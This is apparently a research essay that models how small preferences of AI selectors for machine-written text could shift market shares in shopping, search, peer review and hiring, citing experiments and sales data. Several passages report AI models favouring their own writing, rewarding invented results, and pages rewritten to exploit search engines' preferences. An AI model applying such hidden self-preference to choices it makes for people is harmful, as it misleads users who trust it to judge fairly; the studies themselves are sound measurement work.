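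How fast the best type spreads also depends on which texts are removed. Goldberg and Deb analysed Genitor, a program that replaces only the worst candidate at each step. Even when Genitor picks parents without bias, the best type grows by a factor of at least 2.7 per generation, whereas a paired contest can at most double it. A seller who rewrites only the worst-selling listings works a little like Genitor, but the effect would be much weaker because a few weeks of sales are a poor guide to which description is worst.

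### Decisions and rounds

More choices per round make the change in market share more predictable, but not faster. With a p of 0.51 and a share of 10%, the expected gain in one round of paired contests is 0.18 percentage points. In a round of 100 choices, luck typically moves the share by about 3 points in either direction, which hides the gain. In a round of a million choices, luck typically moves it by only about 0.03 points, so the new share will almost certainly be close to 10.18%. The share still needs 111 such rounds to reach 50%, because producers respond to the choices only once per round.

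The speed at which market share changes therefore depends on how often producers see which products won and replace the ones that lost. It can't be calculated from a figure such as the number of shopping questions an assistant answers per day alone. The time between replacements differs greatly between markets, and the following lengths are only guesses.

An online shop might revise its descriptions monthly. Machine-written listings would then grow from 10% to half of all listings in six months to a year at a p of 0.60, and in roughly five to nine years at 0.51. Graduate hiring has one season a year, so the same change in share would take 6 to 12 years at 0.60 and 55 to 111 years at 0.51. For books, a round includes the time it takes to notice what sells and write something like it. If that takes two years, the change would take 12 to 24 years at 0.60.

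These periods show that a preference of 0.51 is practically harmless where rounds are slow, at least if nothing reinforces it, but could matter within a few years on a site that revises its listings every week. The longest periods are not forecasts, because companies will have replaced their models many times in 55 years, and a preference measured today may not last that long.

Producers also rarely replace everything at once. If sellers rewrite a tenth of the listings each month, one round in the models takes about ten months. An automated seller that tests new wording every night could complete a round in days. The length of a round is worth estimating as carefully as p when judging whether a measured bias matters, and it may be harder to find out.

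### Adding people to the market

People still make many of the choices. If models settle a delegated share q of the decisions and people settle the rest, the effective rate in paired contests is:

effective rate = qp + (1 − q)h

Here h is again the human baseline. Machine-written text gains market share only if the effective rate exceeds 0.5. When people prefer human-written text and models prefer machine-written text, this happens once q exceeds (0.5 − h)/(p − h).

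The product test by Laurito and colleagues can illustrate this break-even point, although they didn't calculate it. For descriptions by GPT-4, p was 0.89 and h was 0.36, so the break-even delegated share is 0.14/0.53, or about 26%. For descriptions by GPT-3.5, p was 0.66 and h was 0.29, which gives 0.21/0.37, or about 57%. GPT-4's abstracts have no break-even point because people already chose them 61% of the time, so they would spread even if no model made any choices.

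The next table shows the effective rate for these three cases at different levels of delegation.

| Delegated share (q) | GPT-4 products | GPT-3.5 products | GPT-4 abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36% | 29% | 61% |
| 10% | 41% | 33% | 63% |
| 25% | 49% | 38% | 65% |
| 50% | 63% | 48% | 70% |
| 100% | 89% | 66% | 78% |

In the product columns, machine-written shares fall as long as people make most of the decisions, even though machines strongly prefer machine-written descriptions. With 10% delegation, for example, GPT-4's descriptions lose ground despite an 89% machine preference for them. In the abstracts column, delegation only speeds up a change that people would have brought about anyway.

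The break-even percentages are very rough because h comes from so few people. An error in h of up to 12 points in either direction would put the break-even share for GPT-4's product descriptions anywhere from 5% to 40%. For GPT-3.5's descriptions, leaving out the "no preference" answers raises h to 0.34 and lowers the break-even share from 57% to 50%. If people like current machine-written descriptions as much as they liked GPT-4's abstracts, there is no longer a break-even point for products either.

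The formula is exact only for paired contests. In a large pool, models' choices can sustain one kind of item while people's choices sustain the other. If only 1% of product listings are written by GPT-4, a model with a p of 0.89 is about eight times as likely to pick any one of them as any one human-written listing, so it picks a machine-written listing almost 8% of the time. While machine-written listings are rare, their share can therefore grow even if only about 6% of shoppers delegate their choices to the model. As these listings become common, the shoppers who choose for themselves increasingly favour the remaining human-written ones. Between about 6% and 47% delegation, the two kinds settle into a stable mixture, and at 26% each has half the market. Above 47%, human-written listings disappear.

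Which version is more accurate depends on how people and assistants search. If shoppers look through many listings, a mixed market seems more plausible. If they see only two or three at a time, small differences in delegation around the break-even point could eventually determine which kind of text fills the market.

### Selection against drift

The models so far ignore luck, and luck matters most when a form is new. Suppose a market has 10,000 places and one of them holds a new kind of text that selectors slightly prefer. It might spread to every place, which geneticists call *fixation*, or it might vanish because its first few rivals happened to win. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, worked out the chance of fixation for a new gene. In a market with N places, each holding one text, his result becomes:

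chance of fixation = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

Kimura's formula has 4Ns in the denominator because he considered organisms that carry two copies of each gene. *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance*, a study of simulated enzymes, has a separate term for the number of copies. Setting that term to one gives the form used here.

With an s of 0.02, which corresponds to a p of 0.51 in paired contests, and 10,000 places, the favoured text has about a 3.9% chance of eventually taking over. Without selection, the chance would be one in 10,000, or 0.01%. A preference that hardly anyone could detect in a single choice makes takeover almost 400 times as likely, although the favoured text still dies out about 24 times in 25.

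Repeated introductions improve a new style's chances. If 50 sellers independently tried the same style at different times, and each attempt had a 3.9% chance, at least one would succeed about 86% of the time. Once the style holds even 1% of the 10,000 places, it has about a 98% chance of eventually taking all of them. Machine-written text as a whole is already too common for bad luck to eliminate, so the formula for a single newcomer applies better to particular forms that models produce, such as a turn of phrase or a new page layout.

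In a small market, luck can outweigh the preference. Suppose machine-written text starts with 10 of 100 places, again with a p of 0.51. Its chance of eventually taking all of them is about 34%, compared with 10% if selectors were neutral, so it still disappears about two times in three. In a market with 1,000 places and the same 10% starting share, its chance of taking them all rises to about 98%.

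The right N is usually smaller than the number of listings. Guerrero Montero and colleagues treat N as a measure of how much shares fluctuate. In language, it depends on how often people use a form, how long they remember it and who talks to whom, and it can have little to do with the number of speakers. By the same reasoning, a site with 10,000 listings where everyone imitates the same 100 bestsellers may behave more like a market with 100 places, so weak preferences would have less influence there than in a market with 10,000.

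Their method estimates s and N together from a series of past shares. They applied it to English verbs with competing past-tense forms and to Spanish words changed by spelling reforms in the 18th and 19th centuries, and it dated the reforms fairly accurately. Researchers could apply the same method to dated product listings. But as Guerrero Montero and colleagues point out, s includes everything that pushes a form consistently in one direction. A positive value would show that machine-written listings had spread faster than chance alone would explain, but not whether the assistants' preferences or the low cost of machine writing was responsible.

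### A simulated market with a neutral control

An experiment with AI agents shows selection and drift in a very small population. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, set up markets of 20 agents that earned money by solving arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. Every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and they differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. No agent received the payment rules or any feedback.

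Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents lost 500 units for each wrong answer. In another, they lost nothing for wrong answers but paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they produced. When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt and the researchers replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt was a rewritten copy of one from the five most profitable survivors. No buyer chose between agents, so selection depended only on the payment rules and bankruptcy.

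The experiment also had a neutral control, in which the researchers removed two random agents each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other random agents. This kept the copying and rewriting but gave no prompt an advantage. Each version ran ten times, for 25 rounds each time.

When wrong answers were heavily penalized, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. When token use was heavily penalized, it fell from 309 to 160 tokens per problem, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, even though accuracy itself was not penalized. Agents that wrote less also calculated less carefully, so selection for brevity also reduced accuracy. The surviving prompts contained instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". If assistants select product descriptions for length or tidy formatting, other traits that often accompany these in machine-written text could spread too.

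Accuracy in the neutral control also rose, from 38% to 67%. With ten runs, that change was not statistically significant, but it is too large to ignore. The model that rewrote the prompts may have tended to make them more thorough, in which case part of the rise to 94% in the market with fines had nothing to do with selection. The final difference of 27 points between the market with fines and the control was significant. It probably understates the effect of selection, because the control replaced about two agents per round and the market only 0.74, so rewriting had more opportunity to change the prompts in the control.

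The same problem arises in real markets. If sellers ask a model to rewrite their listings, the listings will become more machine-like even if no selector prefers them that way. Researchers can't attribute a rise in machine-written text to selectors without estimating what would have happened under neutral choice, and they can run that control directly only in a simulation.

Drift also eliminated lines of descent. Every population began with 20 separate lines, and after 25 rounds of the neutral control, an average of 6.7 survived purely by chance. Where tokens were expensive, the average was 1.3, and in eight of the ten runs every remaining agent descended from a single founder.

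The experiment is good evidence that payment rules can change a population of agents when no agent is trying to adapt, but we can't use it to estimate how fast cultural markets would change. Three wrong answers in a row were enough to bankrupt a new agent, which is much stronger selection pressure than a slight preference for one description over another would create. Pilgrim and colleagues also used only one model and adjusted some settings in a pilot run.

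### Assumptions behind the numbers

The share models assume that the bias stays constant, that copies preserve the trait and that the number of places is fixed. None of these assumptions is quite true. Some lead the models to overestimate the change in share, and others lead them to underestimate it.

A bias can change with time or with market share. Kimura studied an advantage that varies at random from round to round. In a very large population, a favoured variant that has gained a foothold still almost certainly wins if its average advantage is at least half the variance of that advantage. For an average s of 0.02, this allows p to swing between roughly 0.41 and 0.61 from one round to the next. Larger swings can make the variant unlikely to win. In Kimura's example, where the average is a tenth of the variance and the variant starts at 1%, its chance of winning is about 3%. AI companies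 replace their models every few months, so real changes in p are more likely to last for many rounds than to vary independently each round, and a long unfavourable stretch harms the variant more than independent swings do.

Producers may also prefer whatever is already common. In *Weak individual preferences stabilize culture*, Acerbi and de Courson (2025) combined a constant preference for one cultural form with several kinds of social influence. Even the weakest preference decided the long-run outcome in three of the four combinations. The exception was when people chose between two forms and tended to copy the majority. In the version with the strongest conformity, each person looked at three others. A form that began as a small minority could take over only if, in each round, more than one in eight of the people without it switched to it independently of what others did.

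These results support the idea that weak but steady preferences matter, but they don't transfer directly to the lamp market. Acerbi and de Courson assume that people can switch to the preferred form even if nobody around them has it, so the form can never die out for good. Under selection, a form has to be present before anyone can choose it. Replacing their switching term with the selection term from the paired-contest model makes conformity a greater obstacle to the preferred form's spread. With conformity at a tenth of its maximum strength, machine-written text at a 10% share would grow only if p were above 0.54. With conformity at full strength, p would have to be above 0.90.

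A form whose advantage grows as it becomes more common has more difficulty spreading at first. *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* argues that a new trait for communication is of little use until others share it, so it is less likely to reach fixation and takes longer to get there.

Of the assumptions that favour machine-written text, accurate copying is the most likely to fail. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* warns that if people often make errors when they copy, selection may have too little to work with. In the lamp market, a copying error occurs when a seller admires a machine-written listing and writes something similar by hand. While machine-written text is rare, these errors reduce its growth factor of 2p by the share of imitators who write by hand. With a p of 0.51, machine-written text stops spreading if that share exceeds about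 2%, and with a p of 0.60, the threshold is about 17%.

The opposite error, attributing growth to selectors' preference when it came from convenience, is surely more common. For example, a seller might see a successful human-written listing and ask a model to produce one like it. If 2% of the remaining human-written places switched to machine writing in each round for convenience, the machine-written share would go from 10% to half in 30 rounds, even if selectors were neutral. Paired contests with p = 0.51 would take 111 rounds to produce the same change. When the preference is this weak, convenience could easily account for most of the growth.

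Growth from convenience alone is fastest at the beginning, when most writers have yet to switch, whereas growth from selection starts slowly. *Model 3* cautions against relying on this difference, because many processes besides biased copying produce S-shaped curves, sometimes including independent adoption.

A fixed number of places is realistic for jobs, prizes and the first page of search results, but not for a catalogue that can grow without limit. Suppose a site has 9,000 human-written listings and 1,000 machine-written ones, and sellers add another 9,000 machine-written listings because they cost almost nothing to produce. The machine-written share of listings rises from 10% to 53%, although no human-written listing has been removed. Whether the sellers with human-written listings have lost anything depends on their share of *sales*, which may have hardly changed. The models apply best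 to whatever is scarce in a market, usually buyers' money or readers' time.

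## Counting delegated decisions and checking whether models agree

The delegated share, q, is roughly the fraction of decisions in which a model takes part, multiplied by how often people follow its suggestion. If shoppers consult an assistant on 20% of their purchases and buy what it suggests in a quarter of those cases, q is 5%.

It is easy to overestimate both how many decisions people delegate to AI and how often they follow its advice. Surveys usually count people rather than decisions, so a shopper who asked an assistant about one present in ten counts as an AI user even though she delegated at most a tenth of her shopping. And some people who buy a recommended product would have bought it anyway. Suppose shoppers choose between two lamps and 80% end up with the assistant's pick. If those who ignore the advice choose either lamp equally often, only 60% followed it, and the other 20%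 chose the same lamp by chance. Chance matches matter little in a large catalogue. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) reports that when people and AI agents playing customers did the same shopping tasks, an agent and a person chose the same product in only 1.3% of cases.

It is also possible to underestimate q by leaving out anyone who buys from an assistant's shortlist. When an assistant narrows a thousand lamps to three, the shopper makes the final choice, but the assistant has already done most of the selecting. In the earlier pool example, with 10% of the listings machine-written and a p of 0.60, each place on the shortlist would go to a machine-written listing 14.3% of the time. A shopper with no preference of her own who buys from that shortlist will therefore buy from a machine-written listing 14.3% of the time, the same rate as if the assistant had placed the order.

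### How many purchases models settle

The firmest figure comes from sales records. *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* (Kaiser and Schulze, 2026) analysed a year of data from 973 online shops with $20 billion in combined revenue. Visitors who arrived from ChatGPT made just over 50,000 purchases, about 0.03% of the 164 million made through traditional channels. The data end in July 2025, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT traffic underperforms Google in e-commerce study*. AI traffic to shops has grown quickly since then, but even a tenfold increase would bring the share to only 0.3%. The ChatGPT count leaves out people who read a recommendation there and then went to the shop directly or through a search engine, so the true q was probably higher, perhaps much higher.

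The largest figure comes from Salesforce, which sells AI agents to retailers. It reported that AI and agents influenced about 20% of all online orders in the week around Black Friday 2025. That count includes orders that followed a personalised product recommendation, which shops were making long before language models, so the figure is better treated as an upper bound on q than as an estimate of it.

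Surveys happen to give a similar number for a different quantity, the share of shoppers who start with AI. One in five shoppers began their 2026 Cyber Week shopping with AI, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026). Dynamic Business' *Retailers using AI agents are seeing bigger baskets this Cyber Week* reports a Salesforce survey of 501 Australians in which 20% also use AI as their first stop. In the same survey, 78% trust AI's recommendations, though people can trust a recommendation and still buy something else.

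*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes a randomised experiment at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in which peer reviewers could get a model's feedback on their reviews, and 27% of them made revisions. If shoppers followed AI advice equally often, and a fifth of purchases began with AI, q would be about 5%. Shopping advice may work quite differently, so q could plausibly be 1% or 10%.

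At 5%, q is well below the break-even point of about 26% for GPT-4's product descriptions. If people are neutral instead and p is 0.60, delegating 5% of decisions only raises the effective rate from 0.50 to 0.505. In paired contests, machine-written text would then take about 220 rounds to grow from 10% to half of the market, or 18 years with monthly rounds. With 20% delegated, it would take 56 rounds, or less than five years. Uncertainty about q therefore matters at least as much as uncertainty about p.

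### What shopping agents buy

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop to study purchases that people delegate completely. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four, using Amazon listings from categories such as office lamps, staplers and toothpaste. An agent received a screenshot and an instruction to choose something suitable for a typical person. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2025 models that newer ones have long since overtaken. Agents could not open product pages, so the experiment tested the final choice but not the search that normally comes before it.

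The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each category, shuffling the products and randomly varying prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels such as "Sponsored". Because these features varied at random, the researchers could measure how they affected the agents' choices. They then estimated a weight for each product from its features, modeling its chance of being chosen as its weight divided by the total weight of all eight products. This is the same rule as for choice from a large pool.

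A product's position had a large effect on whether the agents chose it. Claude chose a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, but about five times as often when it was in the second or third column of the top row. For Claude and GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could have roughly doubled its price without losing sales. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce the effect. The effect also persisted when they received a plain list of product data instead of a screenshot, so the page's appearance can't be the whole cause.

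All three agents also preferred cheaper and better-rated products, as a sensible shopper would, and were roughly as sensitive to price as human shoppers. A rating 0.1 stars higher raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 15% and 20%. An "Overall Pick" label from the shop raised it to between 20% and 43%. Signals like these bring p closer to 0.5 in a real shop.

Allouah and colleagues tested descriptions separately. They first ran 200 trials per category to find each product's share of the agent's choices, then picked one product at random from those with any sales. They gave a second model the page, the product's features and the competitors' shares, and it rewrote only that product's description, under instructions not to invent features. They then repeated the 200 trials with the same shuffles.

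The rewritten product gained an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. The change was not statistically significant in three quarters of the combinations of product category and agent, but in the rest it was often very large, such as 21.8 points for a mousepad with GPT-4.1 and 23.6 points for a phone cover with Gemini.

We can convert these gains into approximate values of p. If the product started with one eighth of the choices, a gain of 5.6 points means the new description made it about 1.55 times as attractive, for a p of 0.61. The same calculation gives 0.59 for Gemini and 0.56 for Claude. If the product started with 20% of the choices instead, the three values fall between 0.54 and 0.58. These estimates are fairly close to the middle value of 0.60 from the paired-choice tests, even though the products here also differed in price and ratings.

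The comparison doesn't isolate a preference for machine-written prose. The second model tailored its text to beat particular competitors, and some of the original Amazon descriptions may already have been machine-written. As with the ten lamp sellers, the gain would disappear if all eight sellers got equally effective rewrites.

### From order to attention

A model that ranks pages or products affects how much attention each one gets, because people start reading at the top. Suppose the second result gets half as much attention as the first, the third gets a third as much, and so on. Real attention curves vary, but this one illustrates the effect. Among ten results, the first gets 34% of the attention, the second 17% and the tenth about 3%.

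Suppose a human-written page scores 0.91 for relevance and a machine-written page scores 0.90, and they hold the top two places. If the ranking model adds 0.02 to the score of anything machine-written, the pages swap places. The human-written page loses half its readers because of a difference in score that no reader would notice. The effect is smaller further down the list, where moving from fifth place to fourth, for example, increases the attention a page gets by only 25%.

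This amplification happens only when the scores are close and the ranker makes the same choice every time. If the human-written page were ahead by 0.10, the bonus would not change the order. If the ranker put the machine-written page first in only 60% of searches, that page would get about 53% of the two pages' combined attention. Ranking would then weaken the preference, because the second page still gets some readers.

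AI search engines read several pages and write an answer that cites some of them. A reader who stops at the answer has delegated the whole choice of sources. For search, q is the fraction of searches that produce an AI answer, multiplied by the fraction of readers who go no further. If 40% of searches produced such an answer and half of the readers stopped there, q would be 20%. Both inputs are invented, and actual usage figures are a poor substitute. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s influence on ecommerce sales is minimal* reports that 2.1% of ChatGPT conversations involve products people can buy, according to OpenAI, and that traditional search engines still dominate product discovery. The first figure describes how people use ChatGPT, not how they shop. We can't determine q from the second finding either, because Google also places AI answers in its own search results.

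The evidence on what AI search engines cite is better. Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, gave models five pages per question and measured how much of each answer cited each page. With Gemini, an unaltered page accounted for about 20% of the answer to a research question, as expected with five pages. After a model rewrote the page for fluency, its share rose to 27.5%. For shopping questions, the same kind of rewriting raised the share from 18% to 22.5%. If shares of an answer can stand in for choices, these gains correspond to values of p of about 0.60 and 0.57.

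Wu and colleagues also had models compare the most-cited and least-cited pages and write rules describing what the engine favored. When a model rewrote a page to follow these rules, the page's share on research questions rose to 43%. With Gemini, measures of answer quality stayed about the same or improved slightly, so its users would have little reason to object.

### Model reviewers and machine-written papers

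In peer review, the decisions are scores that determine which papers a journal or conference accepts. An analysis described in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* found that at least 15.8% of reviews at ICLR were AI-assisted. If each paper has three reviewers and AI use is spread at random, about 40% of papers receive at least one such review. But q is lower than 40% because the other reviewers' scores also count, and it may be lower than 15.8% because some reviewers use a model only to tidy their sentences. If the model determined the score in about a quarter of the AI-assisted reviews, q would be about 4%. The share of AI-assisted reviews may well have grown since that analysis, which predates the current models.

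Scores in the AI-assisted reviews were about 0.14 points higher than in human reviews of the same papers. If a conference has a fixed number of places, this generosity helps whichever papers happen to get a generous reviewer, which is different from a preference for machine-written papers. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites an analysis of more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews, in which fully machine-written reviews barely distinguished between good and weak papers in their ratings. A reviewer who gives every paper nearly the same score has little influence on which ones get in, which lowers q further.

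In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested the preference itself by simulating a conference. They took 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR and had DeepSeek models write competing papers from the same keywords. One of those models, DeepSeek-R1, then played three reviewers and the person who weighs their reviews. The simulated conference accepted papers with an average score of at least 6 out of 10. On a separate set of real papers, this panel's decisions matched ICLR's 74% of the time.

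The machine-written papers won 66% of the comparisons and lost 26%. Excluding ties, they won 72%, so p is 0.72. Their average score was 6.21, compared with 5.94 for human-written papers, but the panel accepted 78% of the machine-written papers and only 49% of the human-written ones. Many papers scored close to 6, so a small difference in scores led to a large difference in acceptances. The same preference appeared when GPT-4o, Qwen3 or Gemini 2.5 reviewed the papers.

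The machine-written papers had an unfair advantage, though. Running experiments would have been slow and difficult, so the writing model predicted the results instead. There was no limit on how impressive these invented results could be, and the reviewers may have rewarded them rather than the prose. Human judges compared 15 of the pairs, favouring the human-written paper in 57% of cases and the machine-written one in 33%. But Li and colleagues had chosen the pairs with the largest differences in score, where the model reviewers were most likely to be wrong, so these percentages can't serve as the human baseline for all 100 pairs.

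A further test separated style from results more cleanly by having a model polish the wording of human-written papers while keeping their content. Once the model had polished 40% of the text, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, a gain of 0.25 points that is almost as large as the original difference between human and machine papers. The results were no better, but polishing may have made the papers clearer, and human reviewers might have rewarded that too.

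The model reviewers also seemed to respond to subject and tone. Human-written papers with more words about risk, bias or limitations in their abstracts tended to get lower scores, while machine-written papers with more such words tended to get higher ones. After five rounds of revision based on the reviews, 5% of the human papers still had not been accepted. A model made the revisions, so most of the papers accepted in later rounds were partly machine-written.

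### When biases cancel

Over thousands of purchases, an AI assistant's random errors nearly cancel out, but a consistent preference remains. Only buyers, human or AI, with the opposite preference can offset it.

Ten hypothetical assistants each settle a tenth of the delegated decisions. Their preferences for machine-written text, in percentage points above or below 50%, are +8, −6, +3, −9, +5, −2, +7, −4, +1 and −3. These add up to zero, so the market is neutral, although nine of the ten assistants have a bias of at least two points. If the biases were of the same size but all positive, the average would be 4.8 points (p = 0.548), and machine-written text would grow from 10% to half of the market in about 24 rounds of paired contests.

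Preferences rarely cancel out exactly. If the ten preferences had these sizes but a coin toss decided whether each was positive or negative, the average would typically be about 1.7 points from zero. At +1.7 points, the same growth would take about 65 rounds. More assistants would bring the average closer to zero, but only if their preferences were independent.

Both patterns appear in the mock shop results. The table shows how often each agent would pick each position if all eight products were identical, calculated from the weights that Allouah and colleagues estimated. An unbiased agent would pick each position 12.5% of the time.

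| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, first column | 11% | 37% | 13% | 21% |
| Top row, second column | 27% | 12% | 8% | 16% |
| Top row, third column | 23% | 12% | 20% | 19% |
| Top row, fourth column | 15% | 12% | 17% | 15% |
| Whole bottom row | 23% | 26% | 41% | 30% |

The agents favour different columns, so much of the column bias disappears when their choices are averaged. But they all favour the top row, which gets 70% of the choices on average. This agreement may not last, since a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row and the official release reversed that preference.

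Whether the biases cancel out also depends on how evenly the assistants share the market. In the year that Kaiser and Schulze studied, ChatGPT supplied more than 90% of the traffic that shops received from language models, according to the marketing writer Rishi Lakhani. More recently, Meta's Muse placed 53% of the orders made by AI agents, according to the fraud-prevention company Forter, cited in The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026). The two figures measure different things, and Forter presumably sees only its own customers' orders, but both suggest that very few assistants have a large share of the market. If the assistant with the +8 preference made 53% of the delegated decisions in the mixed example, and the other nine shared the rest equally, the average would be +3.8 points instead of zero. At 90%, it would be +7.1.

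### Shared taste and shared mistakes

The evidence suggests that models mostly agree in favoring machine-written text. In the PNAS data, the five selector models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time, a gap of 41 to 59 percentage points.

If each model mainly favored its own prose, the preferences could still partly cancel, because text written by one company's model would do badly with another's. Żatuchin tested this with 21,828 valid trials from the PNAS study. The method subtracts how much all selectors favored each writer's texts and how much each selector favored machine-written text in general, then checks whether models still favor their own text. The remaining preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. When Żatuchin shuffled which selector counted as each writer's own model, 17 of the 120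 possible arrangements gave a result at least as large.

The test would almost certainly have detected a five-point own-model preference, but it could easily have missed a two-point one. Even five points would be small compared with a gap of 41 to 59 points. Whether models share preferences is relevant to Żatuchin's commercial interest in the subject, because if they do, one text can suit every system.

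The result may not hold for every task. Żatuchin applied the same test to an older experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which models answered questions using both a retrieved text and a machine-written one. The own-model preference there was about 15 points. A text that a model writes to answer a question repeats the answer the model would already give, so a preference for its own text is hard to distinguish from a preference for text that matches that answer. With product descriptions, both texts start from the same facts.

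AI search engines seem to share many preferences too. Wu and colleagues labelled each engine's rules with keywords and compared the sets for Gemini, GPT and Claude. Depending on the pair, 79% to 84% of the combined keywords appeared in both sets. Rewriting pages to follow Gemini's rules also increased their share of GPT's and Claude's answers, though each engine's own rules worked better. The second result is more convincing, because two engines can share a keyword such as "comprehensive" and still prefer different pages.

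The preferences varied much more between subjects than between engines. With Gemini, the rules for shopping questions shared only 35% to 40% of their keywords with the rules for general and research questions. Shopping rules favoured practical steps and clear recommendations, while research rules favoured explanations of causes. Models that agree with one another may therefore push product pages and essays in different directions, which makes a single style across culture less likely.

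Models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random guessing would produce agreement a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies, so variety may shrink as models improve.

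How much of this agreement is excessive depends on the comparison. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any measure of excess agreement depends on what we assume independent answers would look like and which models and questions we include. A baseline of one-third agreement is low if one wrong option is so tempting that people also choose it. Models that make the same mistakes on exam questions also don't necessarily share a taste for machine-written prose.

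The finding still undermines the assumption that ten different assistants provide ten independent opinions. If the preferences in the coin-toss example had a correlation of 0.4 with one another, their average would typically be 3.3 points from zero instead of 1.7. Even with a thousand such assistants, it would still be about 3.0 points from zero. A correlation like this makes the preferences unlikely to cancel out, but it doesn't by itself favour machine-written text, since the shared preference could go either way.

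Buyers have little reason to prevent *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or very similar ones. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker separately yet leave them worse off overall than noisier, independent judgments would. It is sensible for a shopper to pick the most accurate assistant, but if everyone picks the same one, there may be no assistant left with an opposite bias to offset its bias.

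## How small biases accumulate in hiring and promotion

In the simulated conference, a small difference in average scores became a large difference in acceptances because many papers scored close to the cut-off. Employers' cut-offs are often much stricter, since hundreds of people may apply for one job. Whoever gets the job then faces new evaluations for years. Since the 1990s, psychologists have used simulations to study how small biases, mostly against women, add up in hiring and promotion. Much of what they found applies to any group that selectors rate slightly too low, including people who write their applications without AI.

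### Short lists

Suppose 1,000 people send machine-written applications to a large employer, and 1,000 equally qualified people write their own. A model scores all 2,000. The scores in each group follow a bell curve, but the machine-written group averages 0.2 standard deviations higher. (In a bell curve, about two thirds of scores lie within one standard deviation of the average.) If you pick one application at random from each group, the machine-written one scores higher about 56% of the time. The table shows who gets through at three levels of strictness.

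| Applicants chosen | Machine-written | Human-written | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half (1,000) | 540 | 460 | 1.2 |
| Top 5% (100) | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
| Top 1% (20) | 13 | 7 | 1.7 |

The ratio rises because, on a bell curve, each further increase in the cutoff removes a larger share of the people still above it. When the employer takes half of the applicants, many are far above the cutoff, and an extra 0.2 makes no difference to them. When it takes the top 1%, nearly everyone selected is only just above the cutoff, so the same 0.2 has a large effect on who gets through.

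Fewer people lose a place because of the bias as the employer becomes more selective. Compared with an even split, 40 people who wrote their own applications miss out when the employer takes half of the applicants, but only two or three do when it takes the top 1%. The ratio matters more for the spread of machine-written text, because later applicants imitate the ones who got in.

This amplification depends on how the scores are distributed. If exceptional scores are more common than a bell curve predicts, the ratio can level off. In the pool model used earlier to calculate market shares, a p of 0.556 always gives a ratio of 1.25, so there is no amplification.

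*Bias in context* (Hardy, Tey and colleagues, 2022) estimated the practical effect of human bias on real hiring outcomes across a wide range of situations and concluded that small biases in evaluations have big consequences.

A single strict cut can turn a small bias into a large difference in hiring. Suppose men and women apply in equal numbers, and gender explains 2.2% of the variance in scores (a measure of how much they differ), with men scoring 0.30 standard deviations higher on average. An employer who took the top 4% of applicants would then hire about 5.3% of the men and 2.7% of the women, so the odds of a woman being hired would be about 0.51 times those of a man. If gender explained 4% of the variance, the gap in scores would be 0.41 standard deviations and the odds ratio about 0.4. Both percentages are plausible. In a 1993 meta-analysis cited in *Insidious Nonetheless* (Du, Nordell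 and Joseph, 2021), gender accounted for roughly 1–5% of the variance in hiring decisions.

Several stages can do more harm than one strict cut, but only if applicants are judged afresh, with the same bias, at each stage. Suppose bias puts a gap of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups' scores. If four stages each pass half of the applicants and each has this gap, the favored group's overall pass rate is about 1.9 times the other group's, compared with 1.5 times for a single cut that passes the same one in sixteen. If only the first stage is biased, the ratio after it is about 1.17, and later stages may shrink it, because the people who passed despite an unfairly low score are slightly stronger on average. Machine-written text probably has most of its influence in the first stage, when the application is all the employer has, because applicants usually have to speak for themselves at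 an interview.

### Language models as résumé screeners

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether language models prefer their own writing, using 2,245 résumés that job seekers wrote before such models were common. The researchers removed the short career summary from each résumé and had a model write a new one of 30 to 80 words from the rest. The same model then saw only the original and new summaries, in random order, and chose the stronger applicant.

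The study's measure of bias is the probability p that the model picks its own summary minus the probability that it picks the human one. A bias of 82% therefore means that GPT-4o chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. The measure equals 2p − 1, the selection coefficient in paired contests.

After statistical controls for quality, the bias was 67% to 82% in six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3, and the largest Llama and Qwen models tested. The much smaller Mistral 7B had a bias of about 28%, and a Llama model with one billion parameters had none. The smallest selector in the PNAS preprint also had hardly any preference. The October 2025 conference version by Xu and colleagues reported 68% to 92%, so older accounts of the study may quote higher figures.

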